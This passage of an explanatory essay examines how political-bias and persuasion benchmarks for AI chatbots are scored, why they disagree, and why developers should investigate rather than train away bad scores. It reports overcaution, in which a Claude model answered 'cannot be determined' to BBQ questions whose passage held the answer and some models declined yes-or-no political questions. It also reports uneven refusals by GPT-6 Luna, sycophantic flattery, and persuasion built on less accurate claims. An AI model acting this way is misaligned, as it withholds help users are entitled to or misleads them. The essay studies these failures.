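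Even after that adjustment, they found a strong negative correlation between two groups of safety tests. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it is too cautious, for instance by declining a harmless question about how to kill a computer process. Researchers created over-refusal benchmarks because refusal benchmarks could not detect excessive caution, so they would hope to see opposite rankings.

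Two tests with a strong negative correlation can still have much in common. A model that refuses everything gets full marks on refusal and none on over-refusal, so both scores depend heavily on how cautious it is. For this reason, Desai and colleagues judge whether benchmarks are distinct by the size of the correlation, whatever its sign. Two reliable tests probably measure separate things if their correlation is near zero, but if it is −0.9, they probably measure much the same behaviour and score it in opposite directions.

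Their analysis of individual test items calls for similar caution. It tests whether one underlying trait predicts models' answers on two benchmarks as well as two separate traits do. On a measure of predictive accuracy, separate traits did better by 0.062 when a refusal benchmark was paired with an over-refusal one, compared with 0.021 for pairs of refusal benchmarks and 0.010 for pairs of over-refusal benchmarks. However, the equation for a shared trait assumes that more of the trait raises both scores, so it cannot represent an inverse relationship. Even two benchmarks that were perfect opposites would seem to need separate traits unless the scores of one were reversed. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of some other benchmarks for this reason.

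Political tests could produce the same pattern. Imagine that test A counts a refusal as neutral and test B counts it as a failure. Across many models, the correlation between A and B is −0.4. Scores on A have a correlation of +0.8 with the models' refusal rates, and scores on B have one of −0.7. A partial correlation estimates how A and B would be related among models that refuse equally often:

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √[(1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²)]

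Here C is the refusal rate. The result is (−0.4 + 0.56) / √(0.36 × 0.51), or about +0.37, so the two tests moderately agree once refusal rate is held constant. Their makers would do better to publish refusal rates separately than to argue about which ranking is right.

Opposite rankings can also come from poor measurement. With six models, a correlation of −0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.93 to +0.52. Even with more models, rankings mean little if the scores are nearly equal. Desai and colleagues excluded four benchmarks because the best model scored less than 0.05 above the median on a normalised scale. In Anthropic's test, the best score was 97% and the median was 94.5%, a gap of only 0.025 as a share of the full scale. A slightly different set of prompts could therefore change which models rank highest.

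A test's format can affect how models rank as much as its content does. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large collection of benchmark results, on 14 tests that both had run. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten of the tests but only 0.25 on the other four, probably because HELM's prompts for those four included examples of how to answer and Desai and colleagues' prompts did not. These averages are rough because the comparison involved only three models, and with three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be −1, −0.5, +0.5 or +1. But if changing a test's format can change how models rank on it, opposite rankings on two tests are not enough to show that the tests measure different things.

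Finally, two tests can share an error. Independent noise only shrinks a correlation, but Saccenti and colleagues show that an error common to both measurements can change its sign. In the simplest case, where the shared error pushes the two scores in opposite directions and there is no other noise:

observed correlation = (true correlation − g) / (1 + g)

Here g is the variance of the shared error divided by the true variance, which is assumed to be the same on both tests. Suppose one grader scores both tests and mistakes length for balance on the first and for preaching on the second. If the true correlation is +0.3 and g is 0.5, the observed correlation is (0.3 − 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or about −0.13. Having a different model or a person grade one of the tests would expose the error.

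If a negative correlation between two tests' rankings holds up under these checks across a few dozen substantially different models, it is good evidence that the tests measure different things or score the same behaviour differently. Such tests can't both be right if they are meant to measure "political bias" in the same sense. If their makers define bias differently, each test may still be valid for its own definition. A buyer who wants a chatbot to help equally with opposing requests should then use the test that scores such help, even if a chatbot that does well on it ranks last on a test that rewards not answering.

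## What does it mean when results differ between groups of people?

A benchmark usually combines the answers of everyone who took part, but a model may affect Democrats and Republicans in different ways. A "group difference" can mean any of these findings:

- Talking to the same model changes the groups' views by different amounts or in different directions.
- One group's shifts match a standard, such as the deliberative polls, more closely than another group's do.
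- One group sees a slant in an answer that another group considers fair.

Any of these can occur without the others. Suppose a model raises support for three proposals by the same 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points in both parties. If Democrats in the poll moved by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 points and Republicans by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the model's correlation with the poll is +1 for Democrats and −1 for Republicans, only because the poll results differ.

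### An average of zero

Suppose Democrats rate the wealth tax 8 on average and Republicans rate it 4. After they talk to a model, the Democrats' average rises to 8.6 and the Republicans' falls to 3.4. If the parties are equally large, the overall average is 6.0 both before and after, so the benchmark records no shift, even though the gap between the parties has grown from 4.0 to 5.2 points.

The same two shifts can also bring the parties closer together. Another proposal in DeliberationBench would require voters to show photo identification. If Democrats start at 4 on that proposal and Republicans at 9, shifts of +0.6 and −0.6 narrow the gap from 5.0 to 3.8.

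When groups move differently, the overall average also depends on who takes part. With 60% Democrats and 40% Republicans, the average shift in these examples would be 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6, or +0.12, instead of zero. Hewitt and colleagues describe their participants as reasonably matched to the US population by gender, age and ethnicity, but the mix of parties may still differ from that in the polls. This could account for some of the disagreement between polls and models.

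### When the overall correlation has the wrong sign

A correlation computed from the average across everyone can have the opposite sign from the correlation within each group. The next table uses invented shifts and parties of equal size.

| Proposal | Poll: Democrats | Poll: Republicans | Poll: everyone | Model: Democrats | Model: Republicans | Model: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.05 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.05 |
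| B | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.10 | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.10 |
| C | +0.6 | −0.3 | +0.15 | +0.3 | −0.6 | −0.15 |

Within each party, people's shifts after talking to the model rise and fall exactly with the shifts in the poll, so the correlation (r) is +1. For everyone together, r is −1, because Democrats moved further than Republicans in the poll but less far after talking to the model.

The opposite error, where the overall correlation is high but the correlations within groups are not, is more dangerous. If the model moved Democrats exactly as the poll had moved Republicans, and vice versa, the overall averages would be identical and r would be +1, although the correlation within each party would be −1. A benchmark that reported only the overall figure would give this model a perfect score.

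### DeliberationBench's results by group

Hewitt and colleagues preregistered, as one of their main research questions, whether the models' influence resembles the polls' more closely for some subgroups than for others. They calculated correlations within each subgroup, for example by comparing Republicans who talked to a model with Republicans who attended a poll. The correlations remained significant for groups defined by party and by initial attitude. A model that moved each party in the other's direction would not produce this result.

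For the US policy questions, people could be divided only by party, because the polls' results by other attributes are unpublished. The finding about initial attitudes therefore comes from the questions about AI chatbots. It is still unknown whether initial supporters and opponents of a wealth tax both shift as their counterparts in the polls did.

Groups can differ even when the correlation is significant in every one of them. Over 29 questions, correlations of 0.40 and 0.85 would both be significant, but 0.85 is a far closer match. Kroner Dale and colleagues say the subgroup results need further investigation.

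### Significant in one group but not in the other

Suppose a new model has r = 0.45 among Democrats and r = 0.15 among Republicans, over 29 questions each. The first correlation is significant (p ≈ 0.01) and the second is not (p ≈ 0.44). These results do not establish that the model influences Democrats, but not Republicans, as deliberation would.

A direct comparison on the z scale, like the earlier one between two models, doesn't support that conclusion. The correlations differ by 0.33, which is only 1.2 standard errors (p ≈ 0.23). The Republican correlation would have to be −0.06 or lower for the difference to be significant on this test.

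The test is rough because it treats the two correlations as independent, although both parties answered the same questions. Redrawing whole topics at random, as suggested earlier for a single correlation, would be better here too.

The average shifts of small groups also contain more random error, which lowers their correlation with the poll. Suppose 130 Democrats and 30 independents discuss each topic, and the true correlation is 0.7 for both groups. Under the assumptions used earlier to estimate the effect of noise, the expected correlation is about 0.55 for Democrats and 0.42 for independents. Anyone who overlooked the group sizes would think the model suited Democrats better.

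Differences between groups are also harder to detect than average effects. If a study has two equal groups, the standard error of each group's effect is √2 times that of the overall effect, and the standard error of the difference between the two effects is twice that of the overall effect. An experiment just big enough to detect an average shift of 0.2 points would need four times as many people to detect a 0.2-point difference between two parties' shifts, and 16 times as many to detect a 0.1-point difference.

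Testing many groups and questions produces false alarms. Even if the parties never truly differed, testing each of DeliberationBench's 65 questions would find about three significant differences on average, and repeating the tests for six models would find about 20. A critic could pick the most alarming one and explain it convincingly, so it is better to choose the comparisons in advance and adjust for their number.

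### Regression to the mean

Grouping people by their first answer creates an illusion of its own. Someone who gives the wealth tax 9 out of 10 may really favour it at about 8 and have answered a little high that day. Their next answer will probably be lower even if nobody has tried to persuade them. This is regression to the mean. When the spread of answers is the same both times, the expected second answer is:

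expected second answer = overall average + reliability × (first answer − overall average)

If the overall average is 6 and the reliability is 0.8, supporters who first average 9 will average 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 8.4 the second time, a fall of 0.6. Opponents who first average 2 will average 6 + 0.8 × (−4) = 2.8, a rise of 0.8. A researcher who looked only at people who had talked to a chatbot might conclude that the chatbot had made both sides more moderate.

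The control group corrects for this, because its members' answers regress in the same way. With invented numbers for the people who discussed the tax:

| Starting attitude | Discussed the tax | Discussed travel | Effect of discussing the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | −0.5 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Opponents | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.2 |

Subtraction shows that the conversation raised support slightly on both sides and narrowed the gap between them by only 0.1 points, compared with the 1.5 points that the raw changes suggest.

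The correction is imprecise when the control group is small. In DeliberationBench, the control group discussed travel and had about 85 people per topic. If a third of them were supporters, the correction would rely on about 28 people, compared with about 85 supporters who discussed the topic. The corrected shift on one question would then have a standard error of roughly 0.26 points, which is larger than either effect in the table.

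Research on deliberation has to deal with the same problem. Goyal and colleagues measure the "softening of stances" as a negative correlation between people's first opinions and their later changes. Random error alone produces such a correlation. If the spread of answers stays the same, it is:

correlation of first answer and change = −√[(1 − reliability) / 2]

If a survey has a reliability of 0.8, measurement error alone produces a correlation of about −0.32 between people's first scores and how much their scores change. The correlation is evidence that deliberation softened stances only if it is clearly more negative among people who deliberated than among people who just took the survey twice.

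Regression to the mean could also inflate DeliberationBench's correlations for groups defined by initial attitude. For example, if three proposals have average support of 4, 6 and 8, and their supporters all start at 8.5, then with a reliability of 0.8 the supporters' ratings will fall by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 points without any persuasion. If this happens in both the poll and the AI experiment, the correlation among supporters is +1. A strong correlation among supporters is therefore convincing only if supporters in the travel group don't show it too. The correlations by party are safer, because an unusually high answer about a wealth tax doesn't change which party group a person is in.

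### How partisans judge the same answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) studied how people from different parties see the slant of the same text. They asked 24 models from eight companies about 30 political issues, including school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty. Americans then compared pairs of anonymised answers and judged their partisan slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) gives 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, or 18 each.

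Head-to-head comparisons are useful when groups disagree about where the centre is. Suppose a Republican places two answers at −2 and −1 on a left–right scale, and a Democrat places them at −1 and 0. They disagree about whether the second answer is neutral, but both think the first is one point further left. They can therefore rank models the same way despite that disagreement.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republican and Democratic users saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. They also saw a slant in models from all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in models from seven. Users saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that in Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's.

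Harrison also reports that Google's and DeepSeek's models were, on average, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Some of the slants in the party counts must therefore have been slight, and the difference between eight companies and seven means little. Both parties mostly saw a slant in the same direction and disagreed about its strength, which matters more. If perceived slant reflected only party loyalty, Democrats should have seen many of these answers as neutral or right-leaning.

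A model made by the Chinese company Alibaba gave one answer that people perceived as left-leaning. It said the United States should abolish the death penalty because it gives people no second chance, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. When the researchers instructed a Google model to be neutral, it gave strong arguments for both sides and said there was no widespread consensus.

Telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant across the models. Users also rated the neutral answers as higher in quality, trusted them more and were more willing to use the model. The neutral answers more often contained words such as "complex" and "balance".

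Polarization Research Lab reports that perceived slant fell most among Republicans. They had also seen more slant to begin with, so the larger drop doesn't necessarily mean they responded differently to neutral wording. If the instruction halved every perceived slant, a Republican's rating might go from −2 to −1 and a Democrat's from −1 to −0.5. The Republican's change would be twice as large in points but the same as a proportion.

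In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round with models released by late summer 2025. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats and independents did, but even Democrats saw it in three of the five models. Readers rated Grok the most left-leaning, whereas several tests of later versions put it furthest right. Grok may have changed between versions, or ordinary readers may notice different things from the graders used in those tests.

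In the same round, members of each party rated answers that leaned their own way more highly than other people did. Yet Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they had scored as unslanted. Hall takes this as a sign that people don't want a political echo chamber. The ratings alone only weakly support this, because someone who likes an answer may be more inclined to call it unslanted. The experiment with the neutral instruction is better evidence because the researchers changed the text themselves.

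These judgements measure perceived slant. Hall accepts that users may see a correct answer as biased or a false one as neutral, and warns that neutral answers can reinforce the status quo. Still, the study exposes a limitation of automated graders. Free Systems reports that models' ratings of slant often differ from people's. Even a much better grader could not match both parties when they disagree if it gave each answer a single score.

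Perceived slant also doesn't show who will change their mind. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, warnings of bias made a chatbot less persuasive, so a group that sees more slant might resist it more. To test that, researchers would have to measure both perceived slant and opinion change in the same people.

### Does persuasion work the same way on everyone?

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock concludes from many randomised survey experiments that people in different groups usually move in the same direction, and by similar amounts, when they receive the same information. They still disagree afterwards because they started from different positions. Coppock argues against the view that people accept arguments for their own side and resist the rest, so that the same message can drive groups further apart.

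Some experiments with AI fit this account. In *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, Petrova (2025) reports that the slanted chatbots in Fisher and colleagues' experiment swayed people regardless of their party. The first version of *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, by Aldahoul and colleagues, found that persuasion did not depend on people's familiarity with language models, news consumption or interest in politics.

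Petrova also reports that people who knew more about AI may have been less susceptible. This may not conflict with the finding about familiarity, because people can use chatbots often without knowing how they work. Neither study randomly assigned people to learn about AI, so other differences between the groups could explain both results.

Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* describes an experiment in which people discussed false or unsupported beliefs with GPT-4o. The researchers told them they were talking to ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson, but persuasion didn't appear to depend on this label. The conversations reduced certainty in all the beliefs associated with Democrats and most of those associated with Republicans. The exceptions were beliefs about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines.

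Those exceptions are weak evidence that Republicans are harder to persuade. The Democratic and Republican beliefs were about different subjects, so the subject may have mattered more than the person. The lack of a clear effect on two beliefs is also not evidence that the effect was smaller for those beliefs than for the others. A fairer test would show the same evidence to Democrats and Republicans who hold the same false belief.

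Whether two groups respond alike can also depend on whether we measure change in points or as a proportion of initial support. In the 2019 deliberative poll, support for the bond for newborns fell about two and a half times as many points among Democrats as among Republicans. But Democrats had started much higher, and support fell by about half in both parties.

Coppock's conclusion is hard to apply to chatbots, mainly because survey experiments typically give everyone in a condition the same message, while a chatbot writes a new reply for each user. Even if Democrats and Republicans respond identically to identical text, a model can move their views further apart by giving them different text. The experiments on AI persuasion are therefore compatible with parallel responses to information, but they don't show that ordinary use of chatbots will have parallel effects.

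### What could explain a real difference

Suppose a large, preregistered experiment finds that a model moves Democrats by +0.6 and Republicans by −0.6 on a wealth tax, relative to the control group. This doesn't necessarily make the model unfair, because whether the effect is acceptable depends on how it came about. Hewitt and colleagues argue that a deliberative poll can be legitimate even when it changes one group's views more than the other's.

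If the groups differ because the model is sycophantic and encourages each user's existing opinion, the difference should follow people's starting attitudes more closely than their party. Democrats and Republicans who oppose the wealth tax would both become more opposed. If the Democratic opponents instead became more supportive, the model agreeing with users' existing opinions would not explain the result.

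The same facts may change one party's opinions more than the other's because they are new to only one of them. For example, if most Democrats already know how much revenue a wealth tax might raise and most Republicans don't, an accurate estimate will mainly change Republican opinions. Researchers can measure what people already know by asking factual questions before the chat. If the difference between parties disappears among people with similar knowledge, it is much less worrying. But unequal knowledge cannot by itself explain why opinions move in opposite directions, unless the groups learned different things or drew different conclusions from the same facts.

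Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that models may shift their answers towards a user's side when they have information about the user's politics. DeliberationBench's suggested opening message limits this personalisation at the start of a conversation, but users could edit the message or reveal their politics later. A chatbot that can draw on months of past conversations has much more information about the user.

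Researchers could test whether the difference comes from the text or the reader by having Democrats read the model's conversations with Republicans, and Republicans read its conversations with Democrats. If the difference between the parties reverses, the model wrote different things for each, whereas if it persists, the parties respond differently to the same words. Reading someone else's chat is less engaging than having one's own, so the effects would probably be smaller, and the study would need many participants.

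**A standard that fits one group better.** If one party matches the polls more closely than the other, the polls could be responsible. The briefing may have answered one party's main objections but not the other's, or one party's opinions may have changed since the event. Luskin and colleagues report reassuring results on domination by advantaged members, but these don't settle the question because party is not one of the forms of advantage they examined. Researchers could check directly by holding a new poll on the same proposals, with briefing materials that both parties' supporters had approved, and seeing whether the model still matches one party better.

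## Why investigate a bad score instead of training it away?

OpinionQA and DeliberationBench advise against training a model to improve its score on their benchmarks. A developer could do this if a model moved people in the opposite direction from the deliberative polls or pushed two parties apart.

### What OpinionQA measures

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public. They used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research polls on topics such as guns, privacy and health. For each question, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers, excluding refusals, with the answers of all the poll's respondents and of 60 demographic groups.

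The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total movement that turns one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by two steps, for example, counts as 0.2. For a question with N ordered answers:

alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

A model's score is its average alignment over all questions, and 1 is a perfect match. Suppose 40% of the public answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all". A model that always answers "a great deal" is at a distance of 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.0, so its alignment is 1 − 1.0 / 3, or 0.67. A model that picks answers at random is at a distance of 0.5, so its alignment is 0.83. The random model scores higher because its answers are spread out like the public's.

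Something similar may have happened in the study. A small early model called ada, trained without human feedback, scored between 0.79 and 0.82 for every ideological group from very conservative to very liberal. The far more capable text-davinci-003 scored between 0.66 and 0.72. Its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rate of more than 99%, but ada may have spread its answers widely because it could hardly interpret the questions. A developer who trained only for a higher score could raise the score by making a model's answers less decisive, without making them more representative.

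Santurkar and colleagues call their dataset "a probe rather than a benchmark". A model that matched human opinion perfectly might also copy human prejudices, and no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. Matching the whole population would be odd too, because if 55% of Americans opposed a policy, the model would oppose it in 55% of its answers and support it in the rest, and chance would decide which opinion each user got.

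In Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), Santurkar repeats that the dataset is "not a benchmark that should be optimized", but also says that models should be more closely aligned with public opinion. These statements are compatible because a developer can try to represent neglected groups better without defining success by the alignment score.

### Why a perfect correlation is not the goal

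Hewitt and colleagues don't want developers to optimise for DeliberationBench, for similar reasons. A model can match the polls through bad arguments or differ from them because it informs people better.

Measurement error is another reason not to train a bad score away. Under the reliabilities assumed earlier (0.8 for the polls' shifts and 0.9 for the six pooled models), a model that influenced people exactly as deliberation does would have an expected correlation of √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.85. With about 43 people per topic, as for a single model in the experiment, the expected correlation would be below 0.7. A model trained to score much higher than expected would be reproducing the effects of who happened to attend the four polls.

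### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure loses its value as a measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed the problem in British monetary policy in the 1970s.

Some of the loss occurs even if nobody tries to cheat. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best bias score. If the versions' true quality and the test's error each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 points. The best of 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations, or 2.6 points, above the mean. Since half of the variance in scores is error, only about 1.3 points of that lead reflect better quality.

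Retesting the winner on new prompts would reveal that kind of exaggeration. A model can also learn habits in training because they raise its score, even though they don't make it fairer or its influence better, and these habits are harder to deal with.

Hewitt and colleagues list all 65 proposals in their supplement and have put their data online. Anthropic has published its 1,350 pairs of prompts and its instructions to the grader. Publication lets outsiders check the work, but it also lets developers train on the material. For example, a developer could teach a model to argue against government bonds for newborns because support for them fell in the 2019 poll. The score would rise, but people asking about a new child benefit that no poll has covered would be no better informed.

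Such training would also teach the model to persuade, although the benchmark was meant to check its influence. This is risky because *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Hewitt co-wrote with Hackenburg and others, found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Its three experiments involved 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. Both had larger effects than personalising the arguments or using a larger model. The models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information quickly.

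A developer who trained for agreement with the polls would aim for particular shifts rather than the largest possible ones, so the loss of accuracy might be smaller. But r doesn't depend on the size of the shifts or on whether the model's claims are true, so it would not penalise a model for causing large shifts with false claims.

A model can avoid looking biased by declining to reach conclusions. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the report that a developer publishes with a new model) contains a clear example. Anthropic tested the model on BBQ, the benchmark of social stereotypes that asks questions about a short passage, such as whether Maria or John is strong. When the passage didn't contain the answer, Opus 4.8 correctly said so 99.9% of the time. When the passage did contain it, the model was right only 72.1% of the time, down from 81.3% for Opus 4.7. It wrongly answered "cannot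 be determined" to about 27% of these questions, which accounted for about 97% of its errors.

Its bias scores stayed close to zero throughout, because an answer of "cannot be determined" doesn't favour anybody. So a model can have an excellent bias score while withholding answers it has enough information to give. This doesn't prove that training on a bias measure produces hedging, since BBQ is not a political test and Anthropic doesn't say what caused the drop.

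To count as even-handed in Anthropic's test, a model has to support opposing requests with similarly strong evidence. An honest model cannot do this if one request asks for research showing that humans are the main cause of global warming and the other asks for research showing that they are not. If 54 of the 1,350 pairs (4%) were like this and the grader made no allowance for it, an honest model could score at most 96%, and a higher score would suggest false balance.

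Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every topic, and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Its written ideal therefore rules out false balance. Whether the score also rules it out depends on the prompts and the grader. Both are public, so outsiders could count the pairs in which the evidence strongly favors one side.

Kroner Dale and colleagues warn about rewarding a model for leaving people's views unchanged, and their warning applies to written traits as well as to scores. One trait in Anthropic's training has Claude present objective data "without suggesting that the human needs to change their mindset". This is a reasonable protection against preaching, but taken too far, it could discourage Claude from telling someone that their main reason for opposing a tax is a factual mistake.

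### The case for training on the measure

If a model writes a full speech for one party and three bullet points for the other, the developer should fix it, and the normal way is training. Llama 4 scored 66% for even-handedness, so far below its competitors that a long inquiry into whether anything was wrong would have been a waste of time.

OpenAI intended its evaluation for training models as well as testing them. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for responses that better fit a set of written traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) adds that the company reinforces the traits through Claude's system prompt and tests each model before launch.

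Rewarding a trait is safer than rewarding the test score, because the model isn't trained on the test itself. But the traits and the grading rules are based on the same idea of fairness, and a Claude model applies the rules. A blind spot in that idea could affect both the training and the test meant to check it.

Buyers also want a numerical score. Fortune (2025) reports that the White House's order of July 2025 bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", and that it names diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as threats to reliable AI. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into their contracts for language models. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had by then accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology.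 A company accused of bias will find it much easier to defend itself with a score of 95% than with a long report on what its model said about taxes.

The two principles can conflict, and a single score doesn't show when they do. If the evidence favours one side of a dispute, a truthful answer will look slanted on a test that rewards symmetry. An agency that accepts the symmetry score as proof of compliance would encourage contractors to sacrifice accuracy, which the order forbids.

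Training on a measure is safer the closer the measure is to the goal. Users want a model to help equally with opposing requests, so a model that does this on prompts it wasn't trained on has learned most of what Anthropic wanted. DeliberationBench is further from its goal, which is for people to change their minds for good reasons. It measures the average shift in opinion, which is only indirect evidence of that.

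### From 95% to 99%

Anthropic has reported scores on its even-handedness test several times. The 99% in the table comes from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on a machine-run news site.

| Date | Models | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
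| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95%, 94% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95%, 96% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% each |

With 1,350 pairs, a score of 95% means about 68 failures and a score of 99% means about 14. If the test stayed the same, chance could not plausibly explain that drop in failures. But Anthropic notes that routine updates to its evaluations change the scores of older models, and The Stochastic Parrot could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for the October figure. Running the 2025 models on the October version of the test would show how much of the improvement comes from the models.

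Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as only "slightly more even-handed" than Opus 5 and reports that it did worse in long test conversations about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to manipulate opinion. A new model can therefore be more even-handed than its predecessor but less resistant to political misuse.

Models with near-perfect scores are hard to compare. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between true pass rates of 99.0% and 99.5% would require about 4,700 pairs per model, if each model received a separate random set of prompts. The score also hides differences among passes, because Anthropic passes any pair that the grader gives a probability above 0.5 of being even-handed. A model whose pairs all get 0.55 would score 100%, the same as a model whose pairs all get 0.99.

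The failures may also be concentrated in a few topics. Each of the 150 topics has nine pairs, so a model could fail every pair on abortion, pass all the others and still score 1,341 out of 1,350, or 99.3%. Someone who mainly asks about abortion would be using a badly biased model. Scores for each topic would show this, although nine pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

The test is still useful as a warning, because a drop to 90% in the next Claude model would clearly mean that something had changed. The published version scores a single reply to a short prompt, so Anthropic could make it more informative by adding longer conversations. It could also raise the threshold for a pass. Anthropic acknowledges that its rubric is a compromise and that a stricter one would fail more models.

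The Stochastic Parrot ran a small test with 36 pairs of mirror-image prompts. One outside grader passed Sonnet 5.5 on all 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34, while another passed each model on 35. The 95% intervals run from 82% to 100%, so these results are compatible with Anthropic's 99% but also with a much lower rate. On a separate set of yes-or-no questions, Haiku declined to answer in 7 of 24 responses and Sonnet in 6. Both models declined to give a one-word answer on both sides of the same question, which is symmetrical but helps neither side.

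### Does the training carry over to other situations?

Training on even-handedness is only worthwhile if it changes what Claude writes outside the test, and results from tests that Anthropic didn't design are mixed. Claude Opus 4.8 was about as even-handed as Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's measure, but under the Washington Post's 30-word limit, many of its answers gave only left-leaning arguments. Without the Post's instructions, few of its answers did, far fewer than GPT-5.5's. In the experiment by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 was also much less sensitive to loaded political terms than GPT-6 Luna.

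Persuasion is a harder case. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained models on traits that include "I do not generate rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views". Claude Sonnet 4.5 nevertheless had the highest average effect of the four models in Chen and colleagues' second experiment, and the models almost never refused to persuade. Anthropic allows outside developers to configure Claude to express their own views, so this isn't necessarily a malfunction. But the trait evidently didn't prevent Claude from following an instruction to change people's minds.

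These comparisons involve finished models that differ in many ways, so they can't isolate the effect of character training. Anthropic could isolate it by giving the same outside tests to a model just before and just after that training. If the trained version did better only on Anthropic's own prompts, the company would know that the training had mostly taught the model to do well on those prompts.

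The tests should also resemble what people ask. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in autumn 2026 and found that about 0.51% of the American ones were specifically about elections or voting. The share had risen to more than 5% by Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most of these users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But for judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding how to vote.

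A slant could matter more in those contests, since voters usually know less about them and may have no party label to guide them. Part of Anthropic's test consists of persuasive essays for and against well-known policies, which are a poor guide to what Claude tells someone who has never heard of either candidate for a county court. The test also weights all pairs equally, so its average doesn't reflect how often people raise each topic.

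### How to investigate a bad score

Suppose a new model has a correlation of −0.3 with the polls on US policy. Suppose also that average support for a DeliberationBench proposal to give every adult $1,000 a month fell by 0.8 points in the poll but rose by 0.5 points, relative to the control group, after conversations with the model. The developer has already ruled out coding mistakes and the other statistical explanations it can check in the existing data.

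**Repeat the measurement.** A new sample of people will show whether the rise was a fluke. The number needed in each of two equal groups, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, is:

people per group = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / effect)²

With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, detecting an effect of 0.5 points takes about 90 people per group. But the developer picked this result because it was extreme, so the true effect is probably smaller. Planning for an effect half that size, 0.25 points, raises the number to about 360 per group.

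Testing new questions is as important as testing new people. The developer could reword the proposal so that supporters of the grants have to disagree with it, and add related proposals that the polls never covered, such as grants for parents only. If support rises only with the original wording, the question may be the problem. If it rises for every kind of cash payment, the cause is probably something systematic in the model.

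For a slant test, repeating the measurement means generating new answers. The Stochastic Parrot found a possible imbalance in GPT-6 Luna and tested it again. In ten new attempts at each version of a request for an email, the model declined the Republican version seven times and the Democratic version once. If it were equally likely to decline either version, a gap at least that large would occur only about 2% of the time. This is fairly good evidence of unequal treatment on that request, but not of a general slant against Republicans.

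To find the questions that drive the disagreement, the developer can recalculate r without each topic in turn. It can then run its previous model on the same questions with the same kinds of participants. If the older model doesn't raise support for the grants, the cause is probably something that changed between the versions, such as the training data or the system prompt. If the older model also raises support, the developer can stop looking for a recent mistake.

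Hewitt and colleagues' method measures how much people's views changed, but Kroner Dale and colleagues point out that it doesn't identify which features of a conversation changed them. Someone has to read the conversations and look for false claims, omissions and flattery. The readers should include supporters of both parties, and they should see conversations from the old and new models mixed without labels. Otherwise they may find what they expect in the suspect model.

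Omissions are hard to spot, but the poll's briefing materials can serve as a checklist. If the briefing has six arguments for the grants and six against, and the model typically mentions five of the arguments for and one of those against, a reader can find the imbalance by counting. A missing argument isn't always a fault, since some of the briefing's arguments may be out of date.

Conversations packed with facts and figures deserve the first and closest check, because the models tested for persuasion relied mainly on supplying information, and the more persuasive set-ups produced less accurate claims. Most of those results come from models instructed to persuade, so the link may be weaker in ordinary conversation. To detect flattery, readers can compare how the model responds to supporters and opponents of a position. If it praises both for their insight and challenges neither, it is probably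 telling people what they want to hear.

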